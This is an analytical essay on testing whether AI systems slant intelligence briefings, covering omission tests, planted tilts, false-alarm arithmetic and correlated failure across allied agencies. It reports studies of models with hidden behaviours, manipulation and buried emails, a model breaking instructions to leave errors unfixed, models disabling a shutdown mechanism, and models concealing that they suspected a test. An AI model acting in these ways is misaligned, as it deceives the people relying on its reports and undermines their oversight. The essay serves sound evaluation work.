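- **Information prioritisation** chooses what analysts read first.
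- **Automated analysis** summarises or transforms the material.
- **Evaluation support** assesses the reports.

In their worked example of prioritisation, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which ten are useful, and has time to look at 100. Picking at random, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. With an AI that labels 98 per cent of images correctly and recognises 62 per cent of the useful ones, the analyst finds three a day. With another that labels 99 per cent correctly but recognises only 10 per cent of the useful ones, the analyst finds one a day. The second AI is more accurate only because it is better at dismissing useless images, which make up nearly all of the total.

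The model measures how many useful items the analyst misses, but not whether those items all support the same conclusion. An AI that finds six reports suggesting a blockade and none suggesting exercises would score higher than one that finds two of each. An evaluator would still need the omission test to detect steering.

Ish and colleagues could not find a comparable measure for automated analysis, which includes drafting, and they suggest holding finished reports to the same standards as human analysts' reports. Because the ministers' decision is the next step after a draft, an evaluator can also count how often the AI's shifts move an estimate across the ministers' threshold for action.

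### Small tilts in the same direction

Suppose an AI adds three points to every threat estimate. An agency writes 200 assessments a year, the correct estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and ministers act on any threat estimated at 40 per cent or more. The shift pushes estimates between 37 and 40 over the threshold, which changes about six decisions a year. The correct estimates in these cases average 1.5 points below the threshold, so with a loss of 50, each mistake does an average harm of 0.75, or 4.5 in total over the year. A ten-point shift would change about 20 decisions with an average harm of 2.5, or 50 in total. The harm grows with the square of the shift, so small shifts do little harm as long as the decisions are separate.

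Small shifts do more damage when one assessment feeds into the next. If analysts begin each quarterly update from the last published figure and the AI adds three points every time, an estimate of 30 per cent passes 40 at the fourth update and reaches 54 after two years. US analysts have to explain changes from their agency's earlier estimates, but few reviewers would query a three-point change. An agency can check for this drift by occasionally asking analysts to estimate the risk from the original reports, without seeing any earlier figure.

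Inflated estimates can also produce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start ignoring warnings after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled weather warnings with this effect included and found that forecasters can do better by waiting for a higher probability than the simple cost calculation recommends. An AI that inflates every estimate instead leads to warnings at lower true probabilities, and ministers may end up ignoring an important one.

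A test on a single crisis would almost certainly miss a three-point tilt. With 16 analysts in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 20 × √(2 ÷ 16), or about seven points. Averaging over 50 unrelated crises reduces the standard error to about one point, which makes a three-point tilt easy to detect. The evaluator should randomly reassign analysts to groups for each crisis, because otherwise the effect of a few alarmist people in one group could be mistaken for a tilt in the AI. The evaluator also has to decide in advance which direction counts as alarming in each crisis.

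Testing the 50 crises separately would also create false findings. In an example from Ish and colleagues, an AI identifies ten types of tank. Even if each accuracy figure has a 95 per cent chance of being within its margin of error, there is up to a 40 per cent chance that at least one falls outside it. Across 50 crises, two or three would show a significant shift by chance alone, and an evaluator who published only those would be presenting chance results as findings.

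Some agencies will have only reviewers' notes on which way each brief leans. If the files are balanced and 41 of 60 briefs lean towards the more alarming conclusion, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1 per cent of the time. Even a clear tilt doesn't prove harm, because analysts working alone may underestimate threats by the same amount.

### One model in several agencies

Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers and model families could cause ministries and allies to fail together, and that secrecy makes it hard to find out how many of them depend on the same few systems.

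Suppose five allied agencies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly putting the risk of a blockade above 40 per cent, and ministers act if at least three agencies put it above that level. If the agencies err independently, ministers act wrongly about 0.9 per cent of the time. If all five use one AI and are always wrong together, ministers act wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Each agency has the same error rate in both cases, so no test inside a single agency would reveal the difference.

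A joint test could show whether sharing an AI brings the five agencies' judgments closer together. Evaluators would give analysts in all five agencies the same invented file. Within each agency, they would randomly assign half of the analysts to an AI common to all five and the other half to an AI that no other agency uses. If the agencies' average estimates typically differ by four points with the common AI and by 11 points with the separate ones, the common AI is making the agencies agree more than they otherwise would.

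The allies would have to tell each other which models they use, though Pozniak and Sania note that states have strategic reasons to conceal this. They would also have to repeat the test after every model update, since a single update could tilt all five agencies on the same day.

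## False alarms, missed cases and what a high score proves

The blockade analyst's agency could test its AI in several ways, such as running displacement experiments or counting omitted reports. Each test relies on a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for harm that nobody can observe directly. Each can also raise a false alarm about an honest briefing or miss a steered one. An evaluator can't count either kind of error on real briefings without knowing which ones the AI steered.

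### Planting a tilt

One solution is to steer some briefings on purpose. Suppose a technician sets up 40 test systems, gives 20 hidden instructions to exaggerate threats, and leaves the other 20 alone. Each system writes a briefing on an invented crisis. A second team, which doesn't know which systems have the instructions, runs the omission test on all 40 briefings. If the test flags 18 of the 20 briefings from the instructed systems and two of the 20 from the rest, it has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The team can do the same with every other measure and keep those that distinguish the two groups. These figures are rough, since two false alarms in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 1 to 32 per cent.

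Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bloom* with an automated testing tool. They used instructions to give models ten quirks, such as trying to form emotional bonds with users. The tool held 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered, and an LLM judge that couldn't see the instructions scored them all. The altered models scored clearly higher for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, because the unaltered model already promoted itself about as often.

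An unmodified model is therefore not necessarily neutral. If it already exaggerates threats, instructing it to exaggerate may barely change its score, and the evaluator could wrongly discard a good measure. Planting tilts of several sizes in both directions is safer. A working measure should rise with an alarmist tilt and fall with a reassuring one, wherever the unmodified model starts. The tilts should also change the model's conclusions and not just its tone, since manipulative cues only weakly predict whether a model changes anyone's mind.

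A measure may work better on some subjects than on others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that a chatbot made to be sycophantic scored higher on its questionnaire than a less sycophantic one. In one study, the gap was wider in conversations about moral questions than in personal conversations.

How an evaluator plants a tilt matters even more. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about that version's hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per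 cent when it also had the best additional tool.

Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time with the easiest combination of training methods and 22 per cent with the hardest, although the behaviours were the same. An evaluator who had used only the easiest combination would have greatly overrated the investigator. The scoring also ignored wrong guesses, so it measured missed cases but not false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that deliberate, narrow training may be easier to detect than a tilt that emerges by itself. So a test that misses a planted tilt is probably inadequate, but a test that catches it may still miss one that emerges by itself.

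Retraining can also cause false alarms. In *Position*, a critique of research on AI deception and other misbehaviour, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences. An LLM judge then classed 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned. An evaluator who plants tilts by retraining therefore needs a third group of systems, retrained on something harmless, to check that the measure detects the tilt and not just the retraining.

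### When steering is rare

A test that catches 90 per cent of steered briefings and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest sounds useful. But suppose the AI steers only 1 per cent of an agency's 10,000 briefings. The test catches 90 of the 100 steered briefings and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900, so the share of flagged briefings that contain steering is:

90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8 per cent

If the AI steered 10 per cent of briefings, half of the flags would be correct. If it steered 1 per cent, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent for half of the flags to be correct. Even to show that the false alarm rate is below 1 per cent, an evaluator would have to test about 300 clean briefings and get no false alarms.

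Srivastav and colleagues studied this problem with ten kinds of "hidden intention", meaning a covert agenda in a model's output that can sway its users. Examples include invented consensus, false authority and political slant. They generated replies to 4,000 prompts, half of them containing a hidden intention, and asked ten language models to judge them. Judges that knew which kind to look for did fairly well. GPT-4.1, for example, missed 12 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean replies. Judges that had to look for manipulation in general did worse. The last column of this table applies the arithmetic above to their average error rates:

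| Judge without a specific target | Cases missed | Clean replies flagged | Flags that would be correct if 1% of replies were steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |

The newer GPT-5.4, which the researchers added later, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more cases. Giving judges the definitions of all ten kinds at once helped, but they still did worse than when they knew which kind to look for.

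Nobody knows how often AIs steer people in ordinary use, so the 1 per cent is an assumption. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because a judge could notice a kind of manipulation other than the one labelled. But the hidden intentions in these replies were expressed overtly and within a single exchange, so real ones are probably harder to find. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU's, will be hard to enforce with current methods.

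This is a stronger argument against judging briefings one at a time than against testing a model as a whole. If an AI slants 20 per cent of its briefings, the agency's test will flag 26 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for an AI that slants none. About 36 briefings are enough to detect that difference with 80 per cent power. If the AI slants only 1 per cent, the test will flag 10.8 per cent, and detecting the difference takes about 11,000 briefings. An agency can therefore detect frequent slanting fairly easily, but will struggle to detect it when it is rare.

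A flag that is right 8 per cent of the time can still be worth following up. If checking a briefing takes a day, and missing a steered one does as much damage as wasting 50 days, the agency should check any briefing with more than a 2 per cent chance of being steered. But it shouldn't treat a flag as proof that a briefing was steered. A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, both tests would flag 81 steered briefings and 99 clean ones, so 45 per cent of the briefings flagged twice would be steered. The improvement would be much smaller if both tests reacted to alarming words.

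### From one task to another

Even an accurate score may apply only to the task that produced it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five of the six tasks were bargaining, arguing the false side of a debate, sharing a common fund, selling a product that might be defective, and rating candidates while secretly attached to one of them. In each task, the researchers varied whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, how large the incentive was, and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed.

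They ranked the models in each of these five tasks by how much each one manipulated when the instructions allowed it. The rank correlation between two tasks is 1 if the order is the same in both and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of tasks and was negative for four of them. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling.

With six models, a single rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and the highest here was 0.55. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong general tendency to manipulate, but it could have missed a weak one. It does show that an agency cannot safely choose a model to draft estimates just because the model bargained honestly.

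The most influential factor also differed between tasks. When models could misrepresent facts, as in selling, the need for manipulation mattered most. When they could misrepresent what they would do, as in bargaining, the instructions or the incentive mattered more. Before running the sixth task, Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted that it would follow the second pattern. But the difference between the two groups was not significant at the 5 per cent level once they allowed for having only six tasks (p = 0.106).

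The sixth task is the closest to intelligence work. The model sorted 20 emails for a manager, under hidden instructions stating that messages on a certain topic would count against its performance. The score was the share of important messages on that topic that the model buried, minus the share of other messages it mishandled. Claude scored zero in nearly every version. Llama scored 0.72 when the instructions allowed manipulation, and still scored 0.20 when they prohibited it from ever letting the topic affect its sorting. An agency could run the same test with reports on A's navy.

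Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Graves reports that Anthropic found two of its models suspected tests more often than they said they did.

### What a positive score may reflect

Suppose an AI leads analysts to estimate the risk in a simulated crisis at 60 per cent when the true risk is 40 per cent. The AI may have a fact wrong, or its training may have biased it towards seeing threats. It may be deferring to worried analysts, or it may be pursuing a goal, its own or one someone has hidden in its instructions. These causes can all produce the same briefing.

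*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have an innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The instructions had been unclear about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and the models stopped disabling the mechanism once the instructions made this clear.

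| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | What the agency should correct and recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The estimate returns to about 40 when someone corrects the fact | The fact, and briefings that relied on it |
| Trained tilt | Estimates of unrelated threats are also too high, whoever asks | The model, and every threat estimate it helped to write |
| Deference | The estimate follows the analyst's stated view | The way analysts put questions, and briefings by analysts who began with a strong view |
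| Pursuit of a goal | When the agency blocks one route to the conclusion, the AI finds another | The AI's access and instructions, and all its work, including earlier test results |

The evaluator should first ask the AI the same question several times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) splits models' errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is random. If 20 answers to the blockade question all fall between 55 and 65 per cent, the error is mostly bias. If they range from 10 to 75 per cent and average 41, the error is mostly variance, and the AI is unreliable but not tilted. Bias alone doesn't prove a tilt, because one wrong date in the file could raise all 20 answers, so the evaluator also has to correct the file and try other crises.

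A goal is the hardest cause to establish. *Model Incrimination* proposes reading the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then changing the situation to test them. Nobody knows the true motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. One of its subjects, Kimi K2 Thinking, sometimes broke its instructions when it had a large number of coding errors to fix, and left them unfixed. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as it should have if it was avoiding effort. If it also knew that the user would disapprove, it should have tried to hide what it had done. When the researchers let it choose between a narrower and a broader review of its work, it never chose the narrower one more often after cheating. They treat this only as weak evidence of innocence, since the model may have misunderstood the choice or suspected a test.

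In the blockade case, an evaluator could let the AI decide whether reviewers see the full file or only its draft. If the AI withheld the file mainly when its draft left out contrary reports, that would be evidence that it intended to mislead.

The cause makes no difference to ministers about to act on the 60 per cent, and the agency can withdraw the briefing without knowing why it is wrong. But the remedy depends on the cause. A rule that every draft must list all 20 reports would probably stop a careless AI from leaving some out, while an AI with a goal might comply and slant the summary instead. The cause also determines how far back the agency has to look. Graves points out that a company can patch its model but cannot recall an intelligence estimate, so the agency needs records of which briefings each AI helped to write.

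### Whether to score political judgments at all

Pozniak and Sania acknowledge the objection that nobody should benchmark foreign policy, because a benchmark may oversimplify contested political judgments and separate them from the people responsible for them. A score can also hide a political choice from a minister who sees only the score. In one test by Phan and colleagues, a judge places a model's reply on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing text, with 3 meaning balanced. Whoever chooses the texts therefore decides where the middle is. If an evaluator placed advice on the blockade between a paper opposing any response and one proposing sanctions, advice to impose sanctions would be at the extreme. If the second paper called for war instead, the same advice would move towards the middle.

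Pozniak and Sania agree that ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would not be useful. They defend their bounded tasks with stated objectives, and add that a test should also state what information it leaves out and which decisions must remain with people. This defense works well when testing whether an AI invented a consensus among allied agencies, which is wrong whatever one thinks of sanctions. It is less convincing when the question is whether sanctions are worth the hardship they cause. An evaluator can report which way the AI leans on that question, but should let ministers decide whether the lean is a fault. If evaluators refused to measure the lean, the AI would not become neutral, and ministers would be less likely to notice the lean.

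### Several measures, fixed in advance

A single accuracy score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a test makes, just as a count of correct answers doesn't show whether analysts' thresholds have changed. When Srivastav and colleagues gave judges no specific target, o3 and another model, Magistral Medium, were each right in nearly three-quarters of cases. But Magistral missed only 10 per cent of hidden intentions and wrongly flagged 44 per cent of clean replies, almost the reverse of o3. An agency that can check only a few briefings would prefer o3 because it raises fewer false alarms, while Magistral would suit an agency more worried about missed cases.

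An average across models can also fall below a limit that some of the models exceed. In the email task, Zaman and colleagues say the stated incentive had little effect because its average effect was 0.079, below their limit of 0.10. But the effect was about 0.2 for Gemini and Grok and below 0.05 for each of the other four models.

An evaluator should therefore report each measure separately, along with its detection and false alarm rates on planted tilts. Using more measures produces more false alarms, as testing many crises separately does, but the agency can choose to act only when a model fails at least two tests. With five independent tests that each wrongly flag 10 per cent of clean models, this rule cuts the share of clean models wrongly flagged from 41 to 8 per cent, though the agency will also miss more tilted models.

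The evaluator has to choose such rules before seeing the results. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored identical sets of answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counted. The share of answers classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. After seeing these results, a developer could defend choosing the lower figure and a critic the higher. Zaman and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance. They required their automatic classifier for the committee discussions to agree with human labels at least 85 per cent of the time, and dropped it when it reached only 76.9 per cent.
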